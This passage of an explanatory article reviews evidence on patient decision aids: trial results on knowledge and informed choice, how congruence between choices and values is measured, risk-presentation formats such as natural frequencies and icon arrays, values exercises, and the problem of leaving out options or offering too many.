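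Smith and colleagues found a much larger gain in *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*. They posted a home test for hidden blood in the stool to 572 adults aged 55 to 64 with little formal education, in disadvantaged areas of New South Wales, Australia. The aid was a booklet and DVD that gave numbers for the possible outcomes of taking or not taking the test. Some people also received a list of questions to ask. The control group got the standard booklet from the national screening programme. People with the aid averaged 6.5 out of 12 points and the control group averaged 4.1, a difference equivalent to 20 points on a 100-point scale.

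People given the aid were also less positive about screening, and fewer of them took the test. *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the trial, calls this influence on choices unusual. It adds that fewer than half of the people used the video, and only after reading the booklet, so the printed text probably accounted for most of the effect. If the people who declined understood the test and didn't want it, the aid succeeded, though a screening programme that wants high attendance might consider the trial a failure.

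The questions in knowledge tests can be basic. *A targeted decision aid for the elderly to decide whether to undergo colorectal cancer screening*, a before-and-after study without a control group, used 15 true-or-false statements. Some of the statements were that screening is a choice, that the tests look for cancer before people have symptoms, and that doctors can remove polyps (growths that may become cancerous) during a colonoscopy. At least 70% of participants got these right before they saw the aid.

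Other statements were harder. Only 4% of participants answered at least 10 of the 15 correctly beforehand, compared with 52% afterwards. Someone tossing a coin for every answer would get at least 10 right about 15% of the time. Many participants must therefore have held mistaken beliefs or declined to guess.

### Recall of the aid's own text

If researchers take the knowledge test questions from the decision aid, the group that used the aid has already seen the answers. *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids to Support Prostate Cancer Screening Decisions*, a review of seven trials, reports that the knowledge questionnaires were "based on the content of the decision aids".

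Remembering facts from the aid is harmless to some extent. A woman considering a knee replacement needs to know how often the new joint becomes infected, and it doesn't matter that she learned the figure from the aid, as long as she still remembers it when she decides. At least one of the prostate trials found that people who had used the aid still had an advantage 13 months later.

Researchers can also write the test independently of the aid. *Assisting informed decision making for labour analgesia*, a trial comparing an aid with a pamphlet about pain relief in childbirth, used 16 true-or-false questions based on information generally available to the public. *The comparative effectiveness of decision aids in diverse populations with early stage prostate cancer*, a trial protocol, describes a 12-question test based on what urology experts said patients need to know. The researchers left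 out anatomy and asked about how serious the disease is and what each treatment means for survival and quality of life. They tried drafts on 10 survivors, then ran a pilot with 45 men.

A well-made test can still be narrow. *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument to measure the quality of colorectal cancer screening decisions* reports results for a five-question version of its test. People who had seen a decision aid averaged 85.4%, compared with 58.9% for a control group. In a different comparison, health care providers averaged 82.1% and patients 74.3%. The people who had seen the aid therefore scored slightly higher than the providers, although this comparison is rough because the samples differ. Their higher score on five questions does not mean that they knew more about bowel cancer than the professionals did.

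A higher knowledge score therefore means that a patient knows more of the facts that someone considered essential to the decision. This is valuable and may be most of what she needs to choose between two treatments, but it falls far short of closing the whole expertise gap. A patient could answer all the questions described here correctly without being able to notice that a probability is wrong or that an option is missing.

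### Weak comparisons

Usual care sometimes means no information at all, so these comparisons may overstate the aids' benefit. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review, also called *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covered trials up to June 2012 and included comparisons between aids. Aids raised knowledge by 13.34 points compared with usual care (42 trials), but detailed aids raised it by only 5.52 points compared with simple ones (19 trials). Much of the benefit seems to come from giving patients any organised information about their decision, and additional detail seems to contribute less.

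Trials on breast reconstruction after mastectomy suggest something similar. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, a trial published in 2025, found that an aid did not reduce decisional conflict (how uncertain and poorly informed people feel about a choice) in a setting where standard care was already good. On the part of the scale about feeling uninformed, where lower is better, women with the aid averaged 18 and the others 19. The trial didn't measure knowledge separately. The paper cites two other trials in which the control group received a leaflet or pamphlet and the aid also did not reduce conflict, despite reported gains in knowledge.

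Reviews of aids for this decision are more favourable. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids for Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven trials with 579 women. Several of the trials gave the control group a pamphlet. Decisional conflict was 5.43 points lower with an aid (1.99 to 8.87), but the aids had no clear effect on informed choice or regret, and the overall certainty was low. Williams, Fine and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Patient decision aids in breast surgery and breast reconstruction reduce decisional conflict*. Aids may reduce conflict somewhat even where patients already get decent information, but the evidence is mixed.

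A hospital that gives patients very little information should compare an aid with very little, because that is the change it would be making. To find out what the format of a decision aid adds, researchers need a control group with equally good information in some other form. The Australian screening trial partly answers the objection, because Smith and colleagues gave their control group a real booklet and still found a 20-point difference, well above the pooled average. However, the test may have covered figures that only the aid contained.

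### When a choice counts as fitting the patient's values

Informed values-choice congruence is the outcome closest to the purpose of decision aids, but also the hardest to measure. *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* acknowledges that there is no gold standard for measuring patients' goals or the match between goals and treatment.

According to Henrard, 13 trials in the Cochrane review used a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice. *Implementation of population screening for colorectal cancer by repeated fecal occult blood test in the Netherlands*, a study protocol, sets out a rule of this type for classifying choices as informed or uninformed. The researchers establish whether a person has adequate knowledge, has a positive attitude to the test, and takes it. The choice is informed if the person has adequate knowledge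 and either wants the test and takes it, or doesn't want it and doesn't take it. The other six of the eight combinations count as uninformed, including wanting the test and taking it without adequate knowledge.

So an aid can improve the result without bringing anyone's choice closer to her values. Suppose that 80% of people act in line with their attitude, with or without an aid, and that the aid raises the share with adequate knowledge from 37% to 60%. If the two are independent, congruence rises from about 30% (0.80 × 0.37) to 48% (0.80 × 0.60). These numbers are invented, but the rise is almost exactly the one found in the pooled trials.

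The risk ratio of 1.75 may therefore partly double-count the gain in knowledge. Henrard also overstates the case when he writes that fewer than a third of patients under usual care choose according to their values, because many of the others may have chosen what they wanted but failed the knowledge test.

The results also depend on the pass mark for knowledge. In the study of older people and bowel screening, which used a pass mark of 10 out of 15, 41% had adequate knowledge and clear values after using the aid. *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument to measure the quality* used a pass mark of 84% and also required people to have had a test that matched their goals. In its samples, 21.2% of the online group and 3% of the clinic group met both requirements.

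For hip and knee surgery, researchers have used a statistical model to predict from a patient's goals whether she would prefer surgery or other treatment. Her choice counts as a match when it agrees with the prediction. This measure has the advantage of separating values from knowledge, but a patient who has thought carefully may count as a mismatch if she weighs her goals in an unusual way.

Randomization offers some protection against these problems because each trial applies the same measure to both groups. Noise alone would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one. The earlier edition of the Cochrane review also found better congruence among people who used aids with an explicit values exercise (risk ratio 1.51, 1.17 to 1.96; 13 trials). But only 21 of the 209 trials in the current edition contributed to its pooled congruence result. If researchers were more likely to report congruence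 when their aid had improved it, that result is too high. Henrard says the reviewers lowered their certainty rating because of possible publication bias.

Decision aids change some choices. With them, fewer people choose major elective surgery, fewer men have prostate cancer screening, and, unlike in the Australian trial, more people have colorectal screening. But little is known about what happens to patients after they choose. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, a summary of the Cochrane review, notes that no trial measured preference-linked health outcomes, meaning whether patients got the results they had said they cared about. Henrard reports that of 25 trials that examined whether people stuck with their chosen option, 20 found no significant effect and five found a positive one.

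### Reviews from 2026

Cochrane has said it will keep updating its review, but in August 2026 its website still showed the 2024 edition. Narrower reviews have covered some of the trials published since that edition.

*Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients With Cancer* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials with 4,303 patients, found in a search up to November 2025. Patients with an aid scored an average of 0.91 standard deviations higher on knowledge than patients without one (standardized mean difference, interval 0.49 to 1.33). A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with an aid knew more than about 82% of patients without one, or about 69% at the lower end of the interval.

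Decisional conflict fell by much less, 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), and satisfaction with the decision barely changed (0.03, −0.42 to 0.48). Brochures, web-based aids and mixed formats all improved knowledge, but only web-based aids and mixed formats were associated with less conflict. Chen and colleagues treat these subgroup comparisons as exploratory. Some of the trials were very small, and the smallest had 20 patients.

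Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, gathered trials from 43 earlier reviews of cancer screening and early detection in high-income countries with universal healthcare. Paper decision aids increased informed choice, with an odds ratio of 4.97 (interval 1.72 to 14.35), but this result is based on only four estimates. An odds ratio compares odds (the number of people with a result divided by the number without it), which makes an effect look larger than a risk ratio would. If 29.5% of people made an informed choice without an aid, as in the Cochrane trials, about 68% would do so with one, though the interval is consistent with anything from 42% to 86%.

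The odds ratio for knowledge was 3.88, again with a wide interval (1.52 to 9.93; seven estimates). Of the 168 trials that Halvorsrud and colleagues pooled across all types of intervention, only 27 had a low risk of bias. Their results support Cochrane's finding that aids help, but are too imprecise to show whether newer aids help more than older ones.

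## Experiments on how risks and values are presented

Researchers test which part of a decision aid people learn from by changing one feature, such as the form of a number, and keeping the rest the same. In 2021, groups of experts reviewed these experiments for an update of the IPDAS standards, and two of their papers deal with numbers. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) covers the basics, and *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) covers effect sizes, graphs and personalised estimates. Neither paper was based on a systematic search, so both may have missed studies with contrary findings.

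### One effect in four forms

An invented screening test lowers deaths from a disease from 5 to 4 in every 1,000 people. A leaflet could report this in four ways:

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Event rates | 5 in 1,000 people die of the disease without screening, and 4 in 1,000 with it |
| Relative risk reduction | Screening cuts the risk of dying of the disease by 20% |
| Absolute risk reduction | Screening cuts that risk by 0.1 percentage points |
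| Number needed to screen | For every 1,000 people screened, one avoids dying of the disease |

If p₀ is the risk without screening and p₁ the risk with it, the last three come from these sums:

relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = 0.001 / 0.005 = 20%

absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁ = 0.001 = 0.1 percentage points

number needed to screen = 1 / (p₀ − p₁) = 1,000

Like the risk ratios in the trials, the relative reduction does not show the starting risk, p₀. A fall from 500 deaths to 400 in 1,000 is also a 20% reduction, though it saves a hundred times as many people. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* gives the example of a press report that ibuprofen raises the risk of a heart attack by 100%, which could be a rise from 1 in 100 or from 1 in 10.

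Trevena and colleagues conclude from two systematic reviews and five further randomized trials that relative reductions make risks look larger and reduce understanding among both patients and clinicians. Giving the baseline risk (p₀) next to the relative figure doesn't solve the problem. The number needed to treat, which is how many patients must be treated for one to benefit, also leads people to overestimate the effect. Trevena and colleagues recommend event rates or absolute differences instead.

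Mixing the forms can mislead even more. Many American guidelines on cancer screening and prevention give benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. If the invented test also injured 5 in 1,000 people, it would injure five people for every death it prevented. A leaflet in this style would list a 20% reduction in deaths and a 0.5% injury rate, which makes the benefit look forty times as large as the harm.

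Presenting risks as absolute numbers does not guarantee understanding. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, dentists read about a gum treatment for patients of whom 4 in 100 would otherwise lose several teeth. The treatment lowered that risk by a quarter, or by half with antibiotics, so it spared one patient in 100, or two with antibiotics. Most dentists got this wrong. Those who saw absolute numbers did only slightly better than those who saw relative reductions, many of whom thought that 25 or 50 patients in 100 would benefit.

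The form can also change what people choose. People tend to avoid risk when researchers describe outcomes as gains, such as the chance of survival, and to accept it when researchers describe the same outcomes as losses, such as the chance of death. In the screening example, the gain version is that survival rises from 995 to 996 in 1,000. An aid can reduce this effect by giving both versions. Bonner and colleagues describe a study of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) in which one group saw the reduction in risk and the other saw how much longer the drug would extend life. The groups were equally confident in their decisions, but fewer people in the second group took up the prescription.

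### Natural frequencies

A positive test result raises a harder question, because the patient has to combine several numbers. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that someone with a positive result is ill:

P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

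Few people can do this calculation in their heads, and 90% is a tempting wrong answer. The calculation is much easier with counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and only 9 of them have the disease.

Researchers call such counts natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* defines them as whole-number counts that keep the relation between parts and wholes visible. The 9 and the 89 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add and divide.

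Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were among the first to test this, in 1995, and *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports their results. Later experiments tested medical students (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*) and managers (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*). McDowell and Jacobs pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, which is the starting point for *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

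| Experiment | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with probabilities or percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 48% | 22% |
| Medical students, average of four tasks | 45% | 7% |
| Managers, average of four tasks | 39% | 20% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, meta-analysis | 24% | 4% |

In one of the medical students' tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 1% to 59%. But most people in every row still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of them had translated the counts back into probabilities before calculating. A decision aid can avoid this difficulty by printing the result, such as "9 of the 98 people with a positive test are ill". Bonner and colleagues advise developers to do the arithmetic for their readers.

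Natural frequencies work less well for several tests in a row. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered randomized trial, found that odds and likelihood ratios were better for that task. In the example, a positive result is ten times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one (0.90 / 0.09), so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of illness start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 10 to 99 after one positive result. If the two tests err independently, a second positive result raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

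### Words, denominators and uncertainty

Numbers also work better than words for describing a single chance. Bonner and colleagues cite a systematic review in which patients understood risks more accurately from numbers, though some preferred words because they seemed easier. Some newer studies suggest that using a number and a word together leads people to overestimate the risk.

Patients also need to know which group a number describes. A doctor might tell a woman who takes the antidepressant fluoxetine that she has a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. She could take this to mean that she will have a problem in 30–50% of her sexual encounters, but the figure is the share of patients on the drug who develop one. Saying "Of 100 people who take this drug, 30 to 50 develop a sexual problem" makes that mistake less likely.

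To compare two risks, people need the same denominator for both. Some readers look mainly at the first number, so 9 in 1,000 can seem worse than 2 in 100 even though it is less than half as large. The "1 in x" form makes comparison especially awkward because a larger x means a smaller risk. In this form, the death rates in the screening example become 1 in 200 and 1 in 250. According to Bonner and colleagues, the form also has a small but consistent tendency to make risks seem higher. A denominator of 100 is easier to remember than one of 10,000, but when one of the risks is as low as 0.1%, giving both out of 1,000 avoids decimals.

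Uncertainty is harder to convey because there are two kinds. If 4 in 1,000 people die, nobody can say which four. The estimate of 4 may also be wrong, because the trials were small or enrolled different sorts of patients. Researchers usually express this second kind as a confidence interval. In experiments with imagined decisions, people tended to avoid options whose probabilities were vague. Other studies found that describing this uncertainty had mixed effects on understanding and trust. Bonner and colleagues report that existing aids rarely mention it.

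A developer who leaves out the interval around an estimate makes a weak estimate look as reliable as a strong one. Including the interval may turn patients away from a newer treatment because it has been studied less. A patient can reasonably prefer the better-tested option, so this reaction isn't necessarily a bias. Bonner and colleagues advise caution because nobody yet knows the best way to explain the interval.

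### Pictures

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100 or 1,000, with the affected people in a different colour. The reader sees both those who have the outcome and those who don't, so the array shows the gain and the loss at once. Trevena and colleagues report strong evidence that graphs such as icon arrays and bar charts help people understand numbers. These graphs also reduce the effects of framing, neglected denominators and vivid anecdotes. The benefits are typically small to moderate.

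People read an icon array more accurately when the coloured figures are grouped together than when they are scattered. Bar charts that show only the affected people tend to make the risk seem larger and make people more willing to take a preventive drug. Bar charts that also show the whole group are often as good as icon arrays. Graphs may not help much with very rare risks, such as 0.2%, so showing an array with four coloured figures in 1,000 next to one with five might add little.

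Developers can't choose a format just by asking patients which one they like, because people often prefer pie charts and clock charts but generally don't understand them well. Plain tables are less popular, but people understand them well, especially older adults.

Interactive features have less evidence behind them. Animated icon arrays did not improve understanding in the limited research that Trevena and colleagues found. The title of a later commentary on a systematic review gives its conclusion: *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*. One small trial was more favourable. In *The Meaning of Screening* (Riches, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), 73 pregnant women used either a game or a brochure about screening for genetic conditions. The game group averaged 21.4 out of 23 on a knowledge test, against 19.6 for the brochure group. Both groups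 scored so high that there was little room for a larger difference.

### Differences between readers

In a survey across 23 countries, the OECD estimated that 19% of adults can do only simple operations such as counting, sorting and basic arithmetic. People with low numeracy (skill in using numbers) overestimate risks more than other people do and are more affected by how an outcome is framed. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial on a collection of experiments, reports that grids of natural frequencies helped patients with low numeracy more than other patients.

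However, reading a graph is also a skill. According to Trevena and colleagues, people with low graph literacy tend to look at bar heights and overlook titles and scales, so a chart whose axis doesn't start at zero can badly mislead them. Some of them do better with plain numbers. Pictures seem to help people most when they are weak with numbers but good with graphs, and a developer usually can't know which readers those are. A sensible default is therefore a simple graph with the numbers and a sentence of explanation beside it.

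Health literacy, the ability to find and use information about health, may matter too. *Addressing Health Literacy in Patient Decision Aids* (2021) found larger gains in knowledge in studies of aids designed to take less mental effort. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the studies varied widely, so something else about those aids might explain the difference.

*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared five formats for information about breast cancer treatment. Women who saw no probabilities rated the risk for hormone treatment at 7.34 on average, and women who saw the probabilities as a picture without a description rated it at 6.44. The format had no significant effect on the treatment the women said they would choose, whether their health literacy was high or low.

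### Exercises for working out values

Values exercises also vary widely. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), another paper for the IPDAS update, reviewed randomized trials of 43 exercises, each tested separately from the rest of the aid. In some, people rank the features of a treatment by importance. In others, they say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a poor state of health, or talk through what matters to them.

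In *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions*, Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) tested several exercises on the same decision. Adults imagined they had colon cancer and chose between two operations.

| Exercise | What the person does | Did choices fit stated values better? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | Marks how important each feature is | No |
| Pros and cons | Lists or rates advantages and disadvantages | No |
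| Allocation of points | Divides a fixed budget of points among the features | Yes |
| Multi-criteria decision analysis | Says how much each feature matters, then sees how well each option fits | Yes |

The second exercise may have done better because people with a fixed number of points have to give less to one feature in order to give more to another, whereas people rating features can call them all very important.

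Multi-criteria decision analysis adds a calculation. It scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by the weight the person gives that criterion, and adds the products. Suppose a knee operation scores 8 out of 10 for pain relief and 0 for avoiding surgery, while exercise scores 5 and 10. A patient who gives pain relief a weight of 4 and avoiding surgery a weight of 9 gets these totals:

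operation = 4 × 8 + 9 × 0 = 32

exercise = 4 × 5 + 9 × 10 = 110

With weights of 9 and 2 instead, the operation gets 72 and exercise 65, so the order reverses.

Values exercises lowered the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6) across the 11 trials that reported this outcome. They also lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations. Multi-criteria decision analysis matched choices to values better than the other methods did. It is closely related to the expected-utility calculation that most developers of decision aids dropped, so the trials give some reason to reconsider that calculation.

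The advantage may be partly circular, because the exercise shows a person which option fits her ratings and the researchers then check whether her choice fits her stated values. If she follows the total, her choice counts as a match even if the ratings missed something she cares about. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge this similarity between the exercise and the outcome. They also warn that users often can't add their own criteria, and that studies of imagined decisions heavily influenced the result.

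Some trials did involve real treatment. In one with 894 women who had heavy periods, information alone did not change which treatments they had, but following it with a conversation about what mattered to them reduced the use of a more invasive treatment. Among 99 people with advanced cancer, conversation improved communication about future care but increased distress and had no effect on decisional conflict.

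A more recent experiment tested adaptive conjoint analysis, in which people compare whole treatments instead of single features. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with experience of other cancers to imagine they had early lung cancer and choose between surgery and high-precision radiotherapy, which had about equal chances of survival. One group only read the information, and another also ranked six treatment features. The third compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, such as one with severe side effects and near-certain success and one with few side effects but less certain success. Software chose each pair based on earlier answers, then showed people which features mattered most to them.

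Neither exercise significantly changed decisional conflict or how clear people felt about their values. Conflict was already low, at 20 to 25 out of 100 in every group. Judging by the average scores, the conjoint group leaned more towards surgery than the others, though one sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction. Its members' preferences also matched their values more often. The odds of a match in the information-only group were 0.42 times those in the conjoint group.

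That last result is shaky. Yılmaz and colleagues devised the measure of matching after collecting the data. They also inferred people's values from paired comparisons in the conjoint group but from rankings in the other two, so matching was not measured the same way in every group. Numeracy also made a difference in this study. The conjoint exercise was associated with less decisional conflict among people who considered themselves poor with numbers, and with more among those who considered themselves good with them.

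Developers have nonetheless built choice exercises of this general kind into at least 22 online tools, according to *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool*. Nine show chances as percentages, nine as natural frequencies and eight as icon arrays, and some use more than one form.

### Where the numbers come from

All these formats help people understand a probability that someone has already estimated, but they don't correct an estimate that is wrong for the patient. In the example of the positive test, the answer of 9 in 98 assumes that 10 in 1,000 people have the disease. If a clinic mostly tests people with symptoms, and 100 in 1,000 of them have the disease, then 90 ill people and 81 healthy ones test positive. The chance of illness after a positive result is then 53%, so a patient there who was told "9 in 98" would greatly underestimate their risk, even if they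 understood the figure perfectly.

This can happen in practice with online calculators that estimate a person's own risk. Trevena and colleagues cite a systematic review of heart disease calculators, which found that they gave different results for the same clinical data. Icon arrays would make each result easier to read but wouldn't show which one was right. Values exercises have the same limitation. The patient with the painful knee can decide how much pain relief matters to her, but she needs another source for the 8 for the operation and the 5 for exercise.

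The probabilities in a patient decision aid come from data on other patients. Bonner and colleagues point out that an objective probability is a frequency observed over repeated events, while a single patient either has the outcome or doesn't. A decision aid can include a figure like "4 in 1,000" only after researchers have followed many similar people who chose the same option and counted how many had the outcome.

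## What happens when there are more options or weaker evidence

Each option added to a decision aid needs its own data from patients and gives the reader more to compare. A table of three options and six outcomes has 18 cells and fits on one page, while a table of twenty options and nine outcomes has 180 cells. The number of pairs of options a reader could compare grows faster. It is n(n − 1) / 2 for n options, so three options make 3 pairs and twenty make 190.

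A sequence of decisions is far harder to set out in a table. Someone with a long illness who faces ten decisions in a row, with three alternatives each time, can take any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. A table describing each path on six outcomes would need 354,294 cells.

The evidence thins out in the same way. Suppose researchers have followed 3,000 patients, and one in ten had a certain complication. The 95% confidence interval around that share is roughly

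p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of patients who took the option. With 1,000 patients on each of three options, the estimate is 10%, give or take 1.9 percentage points. With 150 patients on each of 20 options, it is 10%, give or take 4.8. And 3,000 patients could cover at most about 5% of the 59,049 paths, which leaves no data at all for the rest.

If the steps don't affect one another, a developer needs figures for only 30 alternatives, three at each of ten steps, and can work out the figures for any path from those. But treatments often do affect one another. If doctors reserve a drug for people who got no benefit from an earlier one, figures from patients who took it as their first treatment may not apply to those people.

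### Branches that published aids leave out

Most developers avoid the problem by keeping the list of options short. For *Patient decision aids*, Gheondea-Eladi (2019) randomly selected 20 aids from a public list of tools that follow the IPDAS standards, worked out the decision tree behind each one, and looked for branches that the aid left out.

Twelve of the 20 aids had missing branches. Most presented just two options, and few presented three or four. An aid for people at risk of type 2 diabetes covered lifestyle changes with and without metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, but not metformin alone, which some people might find most convenient. An aid on prostate cancer mentioned that watchful waiting differs from active surveillance but never described watchful waiting. Another, for people who need extra care at home or in a facility, omitted assisted living, even though it exists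 in the country where the developers work.

Eight aids grouped, or may have grouped, several options into one. In one of them, patients saw a choice between taking a medicine and not taking it. Only patients who rejected the medicine then got documents showing that "not taking it" included several options.

Whether these omissions are faults depends partly on the standard used. Gheondea-Eladi counts a decision as informed only if the aid openly discusses every branch of the decision tree, and no readable document could do that for a decision with thousands of paths. Her counts are also approximate, because the sample is small and the paper reports six aids with ambiguous wording in its abstract but 12 in its results.

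Still, a developer can mention an option without giving it a column. If nobody has tested metformin alone, the diabetes aid could say so in one line, and the reader would know what to ask her doctor. Only two of the 20 aids acknowledged gaps in knowledge that mattered to the decision. The wording in some others made the gaps harder to see. An aid on enlarged prostates told readers that studies "don't show that saw palmetto helps". A man deciding whether to buy the supplement couldn't tell from this whether good trials had found no effect or the trials were too weak to find one.

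### What people understand when they see less

The case for showing less rests on experiments in which people understood a shorter display better. *Simpler risk graphics can improve understanding of the incremental benefit* (Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2008) tested the display in Adjuvant!, an online calculator that estimated what further treatment would achieve after breast cancer surgery. The display showed four stacked bars, one each for no further treatment, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, and both therapies together.

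The researchers asked 1,619 women aged 40 to 74 to imagine a patient whose type of tumour made hormone therapy the recommended treatment. The patient still had to decide whether to add chemotherapy, so two of the four bars were of little use to her. Some women saw all four options, and others saw only hormone therapy with and without chemotherapy. The researchers also varied whether the options appeared as bars or as pictographs (icon arrays).

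With four bars, 51% of the women correctly reported how much chemotherapy would add. Removing two options raised the share to 65%, and replacing the two remaining bars with pictographs raised it to 77%, according to the University Record's *Tool designed to help guide breast cancer treatment decisions too complex*, a news report from the researchers' university. The women who saw two pictographs also answered faster, in a median of 28 seconds compared with 42.

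This is good evidence that extra options can make a comparison harder. But the question was about a comparison that every version contained. A woman who was thinking of refusing hormone therapy as well would have found the bar she needed only in the four-option display, so that display would have done better in a test of that comparison.

In a second experiment, *A demonstration of "less can be more" in risk graphics* (2010), the same team removed outcomes instead of options. The experiment had 832 participants. One group of women saw pictographs showing survival, deaths from cancer, deaths from other causes, and the extra survival from treatment. The other group saw only the survival outcomes. Among those who saw the shorter version, 63% correctly reported the total chance of survival with both treatments, compared with 50% of those who saw the longer one.

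The shorter version also made the women less interested in adding chemotherapy. Interest was 43% with survival alone and 50% with all four outcomes, and a replication with 714 women again found less interest with the shorter version. The deleted figures were largely redundant, since the share of women who survive also gives the share who die. Leaving out even redundant information can therefore change a choice. The experiment doesn't show which group's preferences were better.

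Both experiments used members of the public, who may study a graph less carefully than patients do. According to *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, experiments on breast cancer displays have also left out side effects, which patients need to know about to judge whether the benefit is worth having. Including this information would make the display longer again.

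Removing two bars was reasonable in the 2008 experiment because doctors already knew that hormone therapy suited this tumour. The developers of the diabetes aid gave no comparable reason for omitting metformin alone. A short list of options therefore needs good evidence both to fill in the cells and to justify leaving out the other options. Where the evidence is weak, a developer who shortens the list is partly guessing about which options to leave out.

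### Too much choice

A long list might also discourage people from choosing at all. In the best-known study of this effect, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, grocery shoppers came across a display of either 6 or 24 jams. According to OpenJDM's *Option Paralysis*, a textbook chapter, 30% of those who visited the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who visited the large one.

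Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. *Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) pooled 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger choice was virtually zero, but the results varied a lot. More choice reduced satisfaction or the motivation to choose in some experiments and increased them in others. The paper found no condition that reliably produced overload. More choice did seem to help people who already knew what they liked.

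The same three researchers had looked for such conditions directly in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, which reports three studies with 598 participants. They considered whether the options were attractive and seemed varied, whether participants came from Germany or the United States, and whether participants always insisted on finding the best option. Most of the experiments showed no overload. When overload did appear, only the need to justify one's choice made it stronger, according to The Psychologist.

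These experiments don't show that people can manage 24 treatments as well as six, because they mostly measured whether people chose and how they felt about it. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues measured whether people understood the numbers, and someone can happily pick from a long list without understanding it. Overload might also be more likely for patients than for shoppers, because few patients have clear preferences among treatments they have never had, and a clinician may ask them to explain their choice.

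For *Qualitative exploration assessing the acceptability of shared decision-making*, McCallion, Bradley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 physiotherapists and 21 people with bronchiectasis, a lung disease in which mucus builds up in damaged airways. There are many breathing exercises, manual techniques and hand-held devices for clearing the mucus, and reviews have found none of them superior. Both groups feared that a decision aid with too many techniques would overwhelm patients. One physiotherapist expected that some would "end up doing nothing because they've too much choice."

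Physiotherapists also had the opposite worry, that a fixed list would exclude a technique better suited to a particular patient. Nobody had built the aid yet, so the interviews record expectations and can't show whether either problem would occur.

One solution is to group the options and let people open only the groups that interest them. Gültzow, Smit and colleagues (2020), in *An Autonomy-Supportive Online Decision Aid to Assist Smokers*, describe an aid organised this way. It starts with three broad kinds of help for giving up smoking: behavioural support, nicotine replacement and prescription medicines. Smokers can then read about four forms of support, five nicotine products and three medicines, or compare everything in one grid. After early testing, the developers added two combinations, one of behavioural support with nicotine replacement and one of behavioural support with medicine.

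Readers can see what each group contains, unlike in the clustering that Gheondea-Eladi criticised. The paper on the aid that uses this grouping is a trial protocol and has no results. The planned trial compares the full aid with a version without the values exercise and personal advice, so even a clear result would not show whether the grouping helped.

### Letting a formula do the comparing

Multi-criteria decision analysis, the weighted sum from the earlier knee example, goes further by taking over part of the comparison. As a formula, the value of an option a is

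V(a) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is how well the option does on criterion i, usually from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight the patient gives that criterion. The weights add up to 1, so the computer divides each of the patient's ratings by their total.

In this invented example, a patient rates preventing relapses at 10, safety at 6 and ease of use at 4. Dividing each rating by their total, 20, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

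| Criterion | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer relapses | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **0.54** | **0.61** | **0.50** |

Drug B comes first, for instance, with a score of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.61. With 20 drugs, the patient would still rate only three criteria, and the computer would calculate the rest.

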